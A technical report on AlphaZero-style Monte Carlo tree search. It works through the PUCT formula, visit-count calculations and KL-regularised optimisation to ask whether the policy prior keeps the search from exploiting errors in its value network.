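# Does the policy prior keep AlphaZero-style search from exploiting its own value network?

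## How AlphaZero-style search uses its two networks

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go that learned each game by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and reported match wins over the leading chess and shogi engines of the day. A policy network proposes moves, a value network estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move.

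Value estimates are sometimes wrong, and a search for the move with the highest estimate tends to find the errors. AlphaZero-style programs seem to suffer from this less than one might expect. One possible explanation is that the rule for choosing which moves to explore mostly selects those the policy network already favours, so the search may seldom reach the unusual positions where the value network is wrong.

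### The game tree and the two networks

A game tree has the current position at its root and a branch for each legal move. Each branch leads to a new position with its own branches, until every possible game has ended. A program could find the best move by working back from those endings, but the trees for chess and Go are far too large. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves. That makes roughly 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go.

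Programs therefore look a limited number of moves ahead, estimate the value of the positions they reach, and work back from those estimates. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Traditional chess engines work back by minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best move, so the value at the root comes from a single line of play. They rule out a move only for a reason, since a move that looks harmless may lead to a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods to which AlphaZero belongs, instead samples lines of play and leaves many moves unexplored.

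The value network reduces the depth of the search tree by letting the search stop at a position and use the network's estimate in place of the rest of the game. The policy network reduces the tree's breadth by giving each legal move a probability before any search begins. These probabilities are called the policy prior. The name is conventional, and Grill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that it has nothing to do with priors in Bayesian statistics. In AlphaZero, the two networks are actually two outputs of one network.

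### One pass of the search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the search used by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. The search makes many passes down a growing tree. Each pass starts at the root and selects moves for alternating players until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, and the network evaluates it once, producing a value and a policy prior for the moves available there. The pass then backs up the value along its path by adding one to each move's visit count and including the value in each move's running average. The search reverses the value's sign or scale at alternate levels because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

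The selection step is where the policy prior acts. At each position the search takes the move with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average of the values backed up through move a so far. P(a) is the move's policy prior, n(a) is its visit count, and N is the total number of visits to moves at that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, the bonus, relative to the first. The bonus is proportional to the prior, shrinks as the search visits the move, and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

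Suppose the search has made 16 visits at a position, values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and c is 1.25. Here are three of the legal moves.

| Move | Policy prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The next pass goes through B, although A has the better average. If that pass returns 0.50 again, B's bonus drops to 0.26 and A then has the highest score. Move C scores far below both. It has no average yet, so the search gives it a provisional value, called first-play urgency, which is zero in the table. A higher provisional value would raise C's score, but its bonus would still be much smaller than the others' because its prior is much smaller. How long such a move goes unvisited depends on the search budget, which is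 the number of visits the program makes per move played.

When the budget runs out, the program chooses a move using the visit distribution, the share of visits each root move has received. In match play, AlphaZero plays the most visited move, which is not always the one with the highest Q. An overrated move therefore needs many visits to be played, not just a high estimate from one or two.

The search does more than repeat the policy network's preferences. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search and at 3,055 when it simply played the move with the highest prior. On that scale, a 200-point gap means winning three games in four. The search therefore overrules the prior often enough, and correctly enough, to make the program much stronger, and any account of the prior as a safeguard has to allow for this.

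### Where the rule came from

PUCT descends from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of pulls on a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The standard UCB1 algorithm scores each machine by its average payout plus a bonus that shrinks as it is pulled more. Rosin's *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* (2009) added a predictor that weights the machines before the first pull. Its motivating example was Go, where the machines are legal moves and there are too many to try. The paper's algorithm, PUCB, subtracts from each machine's score a penalty inversely proportional to its weight, so in a short run it may never try a low-weight machine.

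Rosin's original analysis proved that, over n pulls, the expected loss compared with always pulling the best machine is at most 17√(n log n) divided by the weight the predictor gave that machine. A bad prior weakens this guarantee. If that weight is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the limit is fifty times looser.

Rosin's theorem does not settle how AlphaZero behaves, for two reasons. First, the proof does not cover the formula used in AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go. AlphaGo used what its developers called a variant of PUCT, in which the prior multiplies a bonus, whereas Rosin's weight set a penalty. Grill and colleagues call the new formula handcrafted and only loosely inspired by bandits. Second, and more important here, Rosin's theorem assumes real payouts, so with enough pulls a machine's average approaches its true value. A value network can be wrong about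 a whole family of positions, and further visits within that family will not correct it. The original theory is about saving pulls and does not include a mistaken evaluator, so any protection the prior gives against one would be a by-product.

AlphaGo took its prior from a network trained to predict human experts' moves. Silver and colleagues also had a stronger policy network, improved through self-play, but the search worked better with the human-trained one, presumably because people consider a diverse set of promising moves while the stronger network had narrowed to a single best move. AlphaGo also combined its value network's evaluations with the results of fast simulated games played to the end, and the combination worked better than either alone. AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor these simulations, so it relied on the value network alone to evaluate unfinished positions. AlphaZero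 applied the method to chess and shogi.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules inside the search tree with a learned network that predicts what follows each move. Errors in that network can also mislead the search. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained on. In Atari video games, the gains stopped at around 100 passes per search, and the paper suggests, without testing it, that a less accurate model was the reason.

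### The training loop

AlphaZero starts with random network weights and plays games against itself, searching before every move. In training it uses 800 passes per search and draws its move at random in proportion to the visits, so that play varies. Each position in a finished game then becomes a training example with two targets: the visit distribution that the search produced there, and the final result of the game. Leaving aside a small penalty on large weights, the network adjusts to reduce

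(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result, v the value estimate, π(a) the share of visits move a received, and p(a) its policy prior. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards actual results. The sum pulls the policy prior towards the visit distribution, so that the next search begins roughly where the last one ended.

Minimising that sum is the same as minimising a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of x from y is the average over moves of the logarithm of x's probability divided by y's, weighted by x's probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. For example, if one distribution splits two moves 90 to 10 and another splits them evenly, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.37, and that of the second from the first is 0.51. Because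 the average uses x's weights, a move with zero probability under x adds nothing, whatever its probability under y, but a move with substantial probability under x and almost none under y adds a lot.

Both networks train on positions that earlier searches chose to play into. The policy network has little chance to learn that a neglected move is good because, as Grill and colleagues note, its target improves only for moves that the search has sampled at least once. To partly offset this, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the prior during training, but only at the root. The value network gets results only for positions that occurred in training games, but during a search it must also evaluate many positions that are never played. Most of its experience is of trained play, meaning the moves and positions common in those games.

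A value network's accuracy outside its training games depends on the data it was trained on. AlphaGo's first attempt, trained on complete human games, had a mean squared error of 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on other games, a gap that Silver and colleagues attributed to the network memorising results. Training on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, nearly closed the gap, with errors of 0.226 and 0.234. But both test sets held positions from ordinary play, so these figures don't measure the error on positions that no sensible player would enter, which are a harder test.

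### Evaluator exploitation and adversarial attack

Evaluator exploitation happens when a search chooses a move because the value network, or a learned model, overrates what follows. For example, White might be able to either develop a piece, with a true winning chance of 0.55, or sacrifice a knight, with a true chance of 0.20. The value network evaluates the first move correctly but puts the positions after the sacrifice at 0.70, because players in the training games gave up a knight like that only when it worked. A search that explores both moves freely will give the sacrifice many visits and play it. Searching deeper may prevent this if the refutation leads to positions that the network evaluates correctly, but not if the error persists beyond the search depth. If the sacrifice has a policy prior of 0.002, however, the search may never examine it, and the program avoids the blunder without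 detecting the network's error. It would also pass over a sound sacrifice with the same prior.

The problem gets worse with more candidate moves. If 30 moves are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.2 too high on average. With three moves, the average excess is under 0.09.

Averaging, as well as the prior, may protect the search from errors in its value network. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero paper that errors tend to cancel because Monte Carlo tree search averages the evaluations below a move, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root. They do not isolate this effect in an experiment. Errors also cancel only if they point in different directions, and those in the positions after the knight sacrifice do not. The average is weighted by visits, so it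 drifts towards the minimax answer as visits accumulate on the moves with the highest values.

Evaluator exploitation differs from an adversarial attack, in which an opponent steers the game into positions that the program evaluates incorrectly, as in the attacks on KataGo, an open-source Go program. The same error in a value network could allow both, but in evaluator exploitation the program's own search finds the error and chooses moves that lead to it. A narrow search might help against evaluator exploitation and still do nothing against an opponent who is free to play moves to which the prior assigns low probability.

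### Three claims inside the explanation

The idea that the policy prior keeps the search from exploiting its evaluator bundles together three claims, and they can fail separately.

**The prior concentrates visits.** The PUCT formula gives a larger exploration bonus to moves with a higher prior, but the bonus shrinks as a move is visited and Q comes to dominate, so the strength of the effect depends on the search budget. AlphaZero trained with 800 simulations per search. In its chess matches it examined about 80,000 positions a second for a minute, or nearly five million per move, so the prior could dominate the search in training without dominating it in match play.

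The value network may be more accurate on positions the policy prior favours, since both networks learn from the same games. But positions that are common in training are not necessarily easier to evaluate. A position in which one side has given away its queen for nothing may be rare in training and easy to judge, while a common middlegame may be very hard. A direct test would compare the value network's errors after high-prior and low-prior moves.

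The claim that the policy prior prevents exploitation by concentrating visits on positions the value network judges well needs its own test, because averaging, deeper lookahead or a good value network could prevent exploitation even when visits are concentrated this way. The natural test is to keep the value network fixed and replace the learned prior with a uniform one, which gives every legal move the same probability. Weaker play alone would not prove the claim, because a search that spreads its visits thinly also searches less deeply. The claim would be supported if the program started to choose moves that its value network overrates.

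## How many visits an unlikely move receives

A low policy prior delays a move's first visit but does not prevent it. The PUCT bonus contains √N, which keeps growing as the search runs, so any move with a prior above zero eventually gets a visit. In a simple position, a little algebra gives the length of the delay. Unless a source is named, the visit counts in this section are this report's own calculations from the formula, not measurements of any program.

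### The first visit

Take a position where one move, the leader, has nearly all the prior and has received all N visits so far. Its average value stays fixed. Another move has a small prior p and no visits, and its first-play value is g below the leader's average. The search picks the unlikely move once

c · p · √N > g + c · √N / (1 + N)

The left side is the unlikely move's bonus. On the right are the gap in value and the leader's own bonus. Leaving out the leader's bonus gives the leading term:

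N = (g / (c · p))²

Halving the prior therefore quadruples the wait, while halving g or doubling c cuts it to a quarter. The table uses values from 0 to 1, with c = 1.25 and g = 0.2.

| Policy prior p | Leading term | First visit, with the leader's bonus included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 256 | about 430 |
| 0.002 | 6,400 | about 7,400 |
| 0.001 | 25,600 | about 27,600 |
| 0.0001 | 2.56 million | about 2.58 million |

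The knight sacrifice described earlier had a prior of 0.002. On these assumptions, a search of 800 visits, the number AlphaZero used in training, would never examine it, but a search of nearly five million, the number it used in chess matches, would examine it within a fraction of a second.

Training budgets are still small. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system that raises its budget from 300 to 800 visits as training progresses. Search needs about 1,000 visits before it tries a move with a prior of 0.001, even if that move starts level with the leader (g = 0). Such a system will normally miss the move unless random noise raises its prior.

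These budgets apply to the root. Positions further down the tree split the root's visits, and most receive very few. A match search can therefore try almost every legal move at the root and still follow the policy prior closely a few moves deeper.

### After the first visit

The first visit replaces the provisional value with an estimate from the value network. After that, the move's prior affects the search only through the bonus, not through the move's average value. How many more visits the move receives depends mostly on the estimate. Suppose the leading move has a value of 0.55, the unlikely move has a prior of 0.01 and a first-play value of 0.35, and the search makes 10,000 visits in total.

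| Value returned by every visit to the unlikely move | Visits it receives out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5 |
| 0.55 | about 100 |
| 0.56 | about 430 |
| 0.60 | about 7,500 |
| 0.70 | about 9,200 |

When all moves have the same value, PUCT gives them visits roughly in proportion to their priors, as the row for 0.55 illustrates. Wu (2019) points out this property in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo. A small difference in value is enough to upset that proportion.

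Now suppose the unlikely move is a blunder that the value network rates at 0.70. The search first tries it after about 430 visits. The leader then scores about 0.61 with its bonus, so the search chooses the blunder on every later pass until the total reaches about 2,700 visits. The blunder becomes the most visited move at around 860 total visits, so a program would play the sound move with a budget of 800 visits but the blunder with a budget of 900.

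The prior therefore delays the search in exploiting a large value error but does little to limit the exploitation afterwards. Choosing the overvalued move takes about twice as long as finding it, because the program plays the most visited move, and the overvalued move must first gather more visits than any other.

The prior delays small errors for longer than large ones. If the network overrates a move by d relative to the leader, the move cannot overtake the leader until N reaches roughly (2c/d)². That is about 2,400 visits for an error of 0.05 and 60,000 for an error of 0.01, however early the search finds the move. This delay comes from the leader's high prior, which keeps adding a bonus to the leader's score. It would considerably protect a network that makes many small errors and few large ones, although a small error also does less harm when the program acts on it.

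All this assumes that the search does not soon find a refutation. But any refutation also has a policy prior, and if that is 0.01, the search may need several hundred visits below the blunder before it tries the refutation once. A narrow search can therefore overlook the blunder at first and, after finding it, overlook the refutation.

The delay applies equally to good moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that a strong chess program recovered winning moves its policy had underrated once it had searched enough.

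### An error behind two unlikely moves

The delay is far longer when two unlikely moves by the same side lead to the misjudged position. Suppose White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White plays a quiet follow-up. The value network correctly values the position after the capture at 0.2 below White's best alternative, but it greatly overrates the position after the follow-up. The sacrifice and the follow-up each have a prior of 0.01, and the follow-up has a first-play value 0.2 below the leading move in its position.

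The search will try the follow-up only after about 430 visits to the position in which White can play it. Those visits have to come through the sacrifice, which looks bad and so receives few. While a move's value stays g below the leader's, its visit count n grows only with the square root of the total:

n ≈ (c · p / g) · √N

Turning this around, N ≈ (g / (c · p))² · n². The follow-up requires n to be about (g / (c · p))², and substituting that gives

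N ≈ (g / (c · p))⁶

With p = 0.01 this is 16⁶, or about 17 million visits. Including the leaders' own bonuses raises it to about 48 million. With p = 0.001 the total is about 20 trillion. The calculation assumes that c is constant, that Black's capture receives nearly all the visits below the sacrifice, and that the sacrifice's estimated value stays the same until the search reaches the follow-up. If Black had several plausible replies, the search would take longer.

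This is the strongest argument for the policy prior as a safeguard. A search that finds a one-move error after a few hundred visits could run for a whole match game without finding the two-move version. The sacrifice's low value also keeps visits away. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, a uniform prior would give each move about 0.029, and the leading term would drop from 17 million to about 31,000. The search would need more visits than that, because it would also spread them over Black's replies, but the difference shows roughly how much of the delay comes from the learned prior.

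Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, prove a worst-case result with the same structure. They consider a chain of choices between stopping and continuing. The reward for stopping falls slightly at each step, so continuing looks like a mistake until the end, where it gives the highest reward. For an AlphaZero-style search that gives both options a prior of one half, each further step roughly squares the number of visits needed. With 20 steps and c = 4, the search needs at least 10²⁰⁰ visits to reach the highest reward, whereas exhaustively searching a binary tree of that depth would take only about a million steps.

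The reward in their chain is real, unlike the one in the chess example, but the search cannot tell the difference until it reaches the reward. If a brilliant combination and a position that the value network badly overrates both begin with a move that looks bad, the search is equally slow to reach either.

### UCT, which has no prior

UCT, the standard selection rule in Monte Carlo tree search before AlphaGo, applies the UCB1 bandit rule at each position in the tree. It has no policy prior and scores a move by

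Q(a) + c · √(log N / (1 + n(a)))

UCT gives an unvisited move the full bonus of c√(log N), regardless of the probability a policy network would assign to it. With c = 1.25 and a value gap of 0.2 between the leading move and an alternative, UCT tries the alternative within the first few visits. In chess it would therefore examine every legal move at the root within the first few dozen visits. A value network that overrated one of those moves would mislead the search almost immediately.

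Weichart (2025) notes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that PUCT differs from UCT in more than the prior. PUCT uses √N/(1 + n), while UCT uses √(log N/(1 + n)).

Because of this difference, PUCT searches much more narrowly than UCT at ordinary budgets. If a move really is 0.2 worse than the leader, UCT gives it about 250 of 10,000 visits, while PUCT with a prior of 0.01 gives it 5. Out of a million visits, UCT gives it about 515 and PUCT about 62. PUCT's count grows with the square root of N and UCT's only with its logarithm, so PUCT eventually gives the move more visits than UCT does, but with these settings only after around 140 million visits in total.

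Some deep lines still take many visits to reach without the prior. Orseau and Munos find that UCT's worst case on their chain is worse than AlphaZero's, because each further step exponentiates the required number of visits, whereas under AlphaZero's rule it roughly squares that number. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, the earlier paper whose proofs they corrected, explains why this is consistent with UCT's reputation for sound theory. UCT visits every position infinitely often in the long run, which guarantees good behaviour eventually, but the period before that can be extremely long.

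A search without a prior therefore quickly finds errors one move away, but it can still take a very long time to find errors behind a series of moves that look bad. An experiment that removes the prior and tests only for immediate blunders would tend to overstate the prior's importance at greater depth.

### Settings that change the delay

The thresholds above hold c and g fixed, but in working programs both vary, and several other settings alter the prior itself.

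**The exploration constant.** MuZero lets c grow slowly as visits accumulate. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), a post by the developers of an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, reports that AlphaZero's published pseudocode does the same. The developers had already suspected their own constant c of causing a problem: in long searches, Leela usually settled on one move and never switched. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) gives the formula, which for values between 0 and 1 becomes

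c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

The value of c is only 1.29 at 800 visits but rises to about 6.75 at nearly five million. This growth hardly changes when a move with a prior of 0.01 is first tried, but a move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit after about 14,300 visits instead of 27,600, and one with a prior of 0.0001 after about 275,000 instead of 2.58 million. The two-move error at p = 0.01 takes about two million visits instead of 48 million. A long match search can therefore get past a safeguard that looks almost unlimited with a constant c.

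**First-play urgency.** According to the same Leela post, AlphaZero treats unvisited moves as lost. The gap g is then the leader's entire value, so the search is narrower when the program is winning. With 800 visits and a leader worth 0.95, a root move needs a prior of about 2.7% to get a visit. That threshold falls to about 1.6% if the leader is worth 0.55, and to about 0.4% if it is worth 0.10. Under this rule, the two-move error takes about seven million visits even with a growing c, somewhat more than AlphaZero's match budget.

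Other programs start from the parent position's value and subtract a deduction. KataGo's deduction is 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves it has already visited. This is small while most of the prior is unexplored and approaches 0.2 once the search has tried the main candidates. KataGo measures value on its own utility scale, so this 0.2 is not directly comparable with the 0.2 gap in the examples.

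**Policy temperature** raises every prior to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature above 1 moves the priors closer together. Leela Chess Zero's current documentation, *Engine parameters*, gives a default of 1.36 and describes the effect as widening the search. *Lc0 options*, last updated in December 2019, gives 2.20. Leela scores positions from −1 to 1, so the table halves Leela's values for c and for the first-play deduction. The last two rows assume the network gives one move a prior of 99% and another 1%.

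| Setting or result | Leela, December 2019 | Leela, current |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of c | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| First-play deduction from the parent's value | 0.6 | 0.165 |
| Policy temperature | 2.20 | 1.36 |
| The 1% prior after the temperature | 11% | 3.3% |
| First visit to that move | about 27 | about 80 |

Without the temperature, the first visits would come after about 1,600 and 515 visits. The current program therefore uses a milder deduction and flattens the priors less. In a real position, the temperature raises the priors of many unlikely moves at once, so each gains less than in this two-move example. But the default settings can change the number of visits before an unlikely move is first tried by a factor of ten or more without changing the network, and the raw policy output is a poor guide to which moves the search will ignore.

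Leela's "smart pruning" setting also makes a late discovery less likely to matter, because it stops searching moves that cannot become the best move in the time remaining. A move first tried near the end of the search, whether a blunder or a winning combination, may therefore get no chance to catch up.

**Noise at the root.** In AlphaZero and KataGo, the noise added during training makes up a quarter of the root prior. If a move has a raw prior of 0.001 and draws 20% of the noise, its prior becomes about 0.05. KataGo also removes the first-play deduction at the root when noise is on, so the search would try the move after about 15 visits instead of 1,000.

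A single visit may not be enough to show that an unlikely move is good. Wu observed in informal tests that when a good move was tried because of noise but its first evaluation was unfavourable, the search abandoned it and never found that it was good. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits to any root move that has received at least one. The minimum is the square root of 2 · P · N, where P is the move's noisy prior and N is the number of visits in the search, so a move with a prior of 0.05 in a 600-visit search gets about eight. Afterwards KataGo removes the extra visits from the training target unless the move turned out to be good, so that the policy network does not learn the noise.

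Both devices act only at the root. In the two-move example, noise can lead the search to try the sacrifice, but the follow-up keeps its low prior until the program plays the sacrifice in a training game and the follow-up becomes a root move. According to Leela's documentation, the noise is normally off in match play.

KataGo also turns off exploration noise for most of its training moves. In its main run, only a quarter of turns got a full search, of 600 visits at first and 1,000 later. The other turns got 100 visits, later 200, with no noise. Wu notes that searches with small budgets usually stay close to the policy prior. Most of the moves in KataGo's training games therefore came from narrow searches.

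## PUCT as an approximate KL-regularised optimisation

PUCT chooses one visit at a time, but *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al.) proves that the overall distribution of its visits approaches the solution of an optimisation problem, which rewards high search values and penalises departures from the policy prior. Many reinforcement-learning methods solve problems of this kind, and the penalty keeps a policy from changing too much in response to unreliable estimates. The theorem supports the idea that the prior is a safeguard less than it seems to, because PUCT's penalty hardly restrains unlikely moves once the search has values for them.

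### The objective and its solution

Let K be the number of legal moves in a position. The smoothed visit distribution gives each move one extra visit, which avoids division by zero:

π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (K + N)

The proof also needs a multiplier:

λ_N = c · √N / (K + N)

With these two definitions, the PUCT score becomes

Q(a) + λ_N · P(a) / π̂(a)

The bonus is large when a move's share of the visits is small relative to its prior. Now consider every possible way, y, of dividing probability among the moves, and choose the one that maximises

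Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ_N · KL(P, y)

The first term is the average search value of a move drawn from y. The second is the KL divergence of the prior from y, Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), multiplied by λ_N. The best y puts all its probability on the move with the highest Q when λ_N is zero, and approaches the prior as λ_N becomes very large.

Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a simple way to find the solution. At the best y, all moves have the same PUCT score, because otherwise moving a little probability towards a higher-scoring move would improve the objective. Calling the common score α and rearranging gives

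y*(a) = λ_N · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

Here α is the number that makes the shares add up to one. It exceeds the highest Q by at most λ_N and can be found with a short numerical search. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) uses this formula to analyse a version of MuZero that searches only a sample of the possible actions.

In a long search, the formula reproduces the earlier result that an inferior move's visit count grows only in proportion to √N, so its share of visits keeps shrinking.

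### How closely the visits follow the solution

The first of the two main propositions is about the direction of each step. Treat the visit counts as if they could change continuously, hold Q and λ_N fixed, and ask how quickly the objective rises as move a receives more visits. The rate is

(PUCT score of a − average PUCT score) / (K + N)

with the average weighted by π̂. Only the first term differs between moves, so the move with the highest PUCT score is also the one that raises the objective fastest. In symbols, PUCT selects

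a* = argmax ∂/∂n(a) [Σ π̂(b) Q(b) − λ_N · KL(P, π̂)]

As Weichart points out, n(a) and N increase together in this derivative, so visiting one move slightly lowers every other move's share of the visits. PUCT is therefore a form of hill climbing that can only move in steps of one whole visit.

The second proposition is that the selected move never has more than its target share:

π̂(a*) ≤ y*(a*)

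The proof uses the fact that a move's PUCT score minus α equals λ_N · P(a) · (1/π̂(a) − 1/y*(a)), which is negative for any move whose π̂(a) is above its target y*(a). Both distributions sum to one, so at least one move must be at or below its target, and the highest-scoring move is one of these. Both propositions assume that every move has a positive prior.

If the target y* stays constant throughout the search, the largest gap between a move's share and its target is at most

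(K − 1) / (K + N)

For a chess position with 35 legal moves and a search of 800 visits, the limit is about 4 percentage points. For a Go position with 250 legal moves, it is about 24 points, which is too loose to be very informative about a typical move. With five million visits, the limit is negligible in both games.

In practice, the target y* changes during the search, because λ_N changes with every visit and Q changes as the search evaluates more positions. The change in Q is often sharpest when a move's first evaluation replaces its provisional value. In the earlier example of a blunder that the value network rates at 0.70, y* gives the blunder about 61% as soon as the search first tries it, at about 430 visits, but the blunder does not become the most visited move until around 860.

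Grill and colleagues consider this lag a defect, because the search may need many more visits before the visit distribution reflects a promising discovery. The lag is useful when a move looks promising only because of an error in the value network. But the lag comes from choosing moves by visit count, so a program that played directly from y* would not have it.

### The penalty weakens as the search runs

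Once the visits greatly outnumber the legal moves, λ_N is close to c/√N, so a search with a hundred times as many visits has about a tenth of the penalty for departing from the prior. With two legal moves and c fixed at 1.25, λ_N is about 0.12 after 100 visits, 0.044 after 800 and 0.00125 after a million. In AlphaZero's pseudocode, c grows with the visit count, which slows the decline. At nearly five million visits, λ_N is about 0.003 instead of 0.0006. The penalty in a match search of that length is still more than ten times weaker than in an 800-visit training search.

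### Why the order of the KL divergence matters

KL(P, y) weights each move by its prior, so a move with almost no prior adds almost nothing to the penalty. PUCT's penalty therefore discourages the search from taking probability away from moves with a high prior, but does little to control which other moves receive that probability.

Most reinforcement-learning methods with a KL penalty use the opposite order, KL(y, P), which weights each move by its new probability. Concentrating on a move that the prior considered nearly impossible is then expensive. The solution is

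y(a) ∝ P(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose two moves have search values of 0.5 and 0.9, with c = 1.25 and N = 800, so λ_N is about 0.044. The table shows how much probability the second move receives.

| Prior of the second move | Share with KL(P, y), as in PUCT | Share with KL(y, P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 89% | 90% |
| 0.000001 | 89% | 0.9% |

Cutting the second move's prior from 0.001 to 0.000001 has no visible effect with KL(P, y), the order PUCT uses, but nearly eliminates the move with KL(y, P). This is because giving the second move 89% raises the average value by about 0.36, and the penalty for doing so depends on the order. With KL(P, y), the penalty is about 0.10 for either prior, nearly all of it from the first move's fall to 11%. With KL(y, P), it is about 0.26 for the larger prior, but about 0.53 for the smaller one, which is more than the 0.36 gain.

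With the KL arguments in PUCT's order, the first move's share approaches λ_N/d as the second move's prior approaches zero, where d is the second move's advantage in value, if λ_N is smaller than d. The second move therefore takes the majority once λ_N falls below d/2, which happens after roughly (2c/d)² visits. This threshold is the same as in the earlier calculation for small errors, and it doesn't depend on how unlikely the move was. If the 0.9 is a mistake by the value network, the mistaken move's share under PUCT's objective is almost as large at a prior of one in a million as at one in a thousand.

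The effect of a longer search is clearer when the second move has a smaller advantage. In this example, its prior is 0.001 and its search value is 0.05 higher than the first move's.

| Visits N | λ_N | Share with KL(P, y) | Share with KL(y, P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 13% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 75% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125 | 97.5% | nearly 100% |

A KL penalty with its arguments in the opposite order protects against overrated moves for longer, but this protection also fails if the penalty's multiplier keeps falling. The protection therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as the order of its arguments, and an explicit KL penalty used in training need not shrink as PUCT's does.

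### The search has to measure the values first

These examples assume Q has already been measured, but a real search has only a provisional value for a move until it visits that move. At either prior in the first table, an 800-visit search would never try the second move, even if its provisional value matched the first move's. The program would therefore play the first move, although the optimum for the true search values gives the second move 89% probability.

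This does not contradict the theorem. If the second move has a provisional value of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the optimum at a prior of 0.001 assigns it a probability of only about 0.02%, and ignoring it is correct given the current estimates. The theorem describes how the search responds to its current values, but doesn't guarantee that those values are correct or that the search has examined the moves whose values would change its choice.

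UCT also has a regularised objective. Grill and colleagues showed that its visit distribution approaches the policy y that solves an optimisation problem with the penalty 2 − 2Σ√(P(a)·y(a)), where the prior P is uniform. This penalty pulls the search towards trying all moves equally. Regularisation therefore keeps the search near trained play only if the reference policy, which the penalty keeps y close to, is learned.

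The same derivation gives a selection rule for the opposite KL order:

Q(a) + (c/√N) · log(P(a) / (1 + n(a)))

This rule can exclude a move permanently. Suppose an unvisited move has a prior of 0.01 and a provisional value 0.2 below the leader's. With c = 1.25, its bonus exceeds the leader's by at most about 0.09, at around 740 visits. That is less than the 0.2 gap in value, so the search never tries the move. PUCT would try it after about 430 visits. A rule of this kind would be a much stronger safeguard than PUCT's, but it would also stop the search from ever trying a winning move with the same prior and provisional value.

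### Playing and training from the exact solution

Grill and colleagues treated the visit distribution as an imperfect approximation of y* and tested y* in its place. They modified a scaled-down MuZero to use y* for choosing actions, for sampling inside the search, and as the training target for its policy. They compared the programs over eight training runs on the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions.

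With 5 passes per search, the program with all three changes learned faster than MuZero and reached a clearly higher score. From about 24 passes the two reached comparable levels, and at 50 the modified program was only slightly ahead. At 5 passes, most of the gain came from the new training target. Visit counts are a crude target with so few passes, since at least 13 of the 18 actions receive no visits. At 50 passes, the gain came mainly from sampling inside the search. The team had tuned the settings for the original MuZero, so tuning does not explain the modified program's lead.

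The experiments measured scores, not how often the programs chose overrated actions. But two of the changes would remove delays that help keep the search from exploiting the value network's errors. Random sampling can reach a move that PUCT's deterministic rule would leave unvisited. By a rough calculation, a move with a prior of 0.001 and a provisional value 0.2 below the leader's has about a one in five chance of being visited during an 800-pass search, and no chance under PUCT. If the value network then overrates the move, y* changes immediately, without waiting for visits to accumulate.

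Frankston and Howard extended the idea in January 2026 with an algorithm called RMCTS. It gives each move a number of passes roughly proportional to its prior before computing any of the values below. It then calculates y* at every position, working from the leaves back to the root. Because the search tree doesn't depend on the values, the program can evaluate all positions at the same depth in one batch. When searching from a single position, RMCTS was often more than 40 times faster than ordinary AlphaZero search.

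In 64 games of Othello with 256 passes on each side, RMCTS lost by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 passes against 256, it won by 7.2 discs and still took less than a tenth of the time. Frankston and Howard think it lost the match with equal passes because its search did not adapt to what it found.

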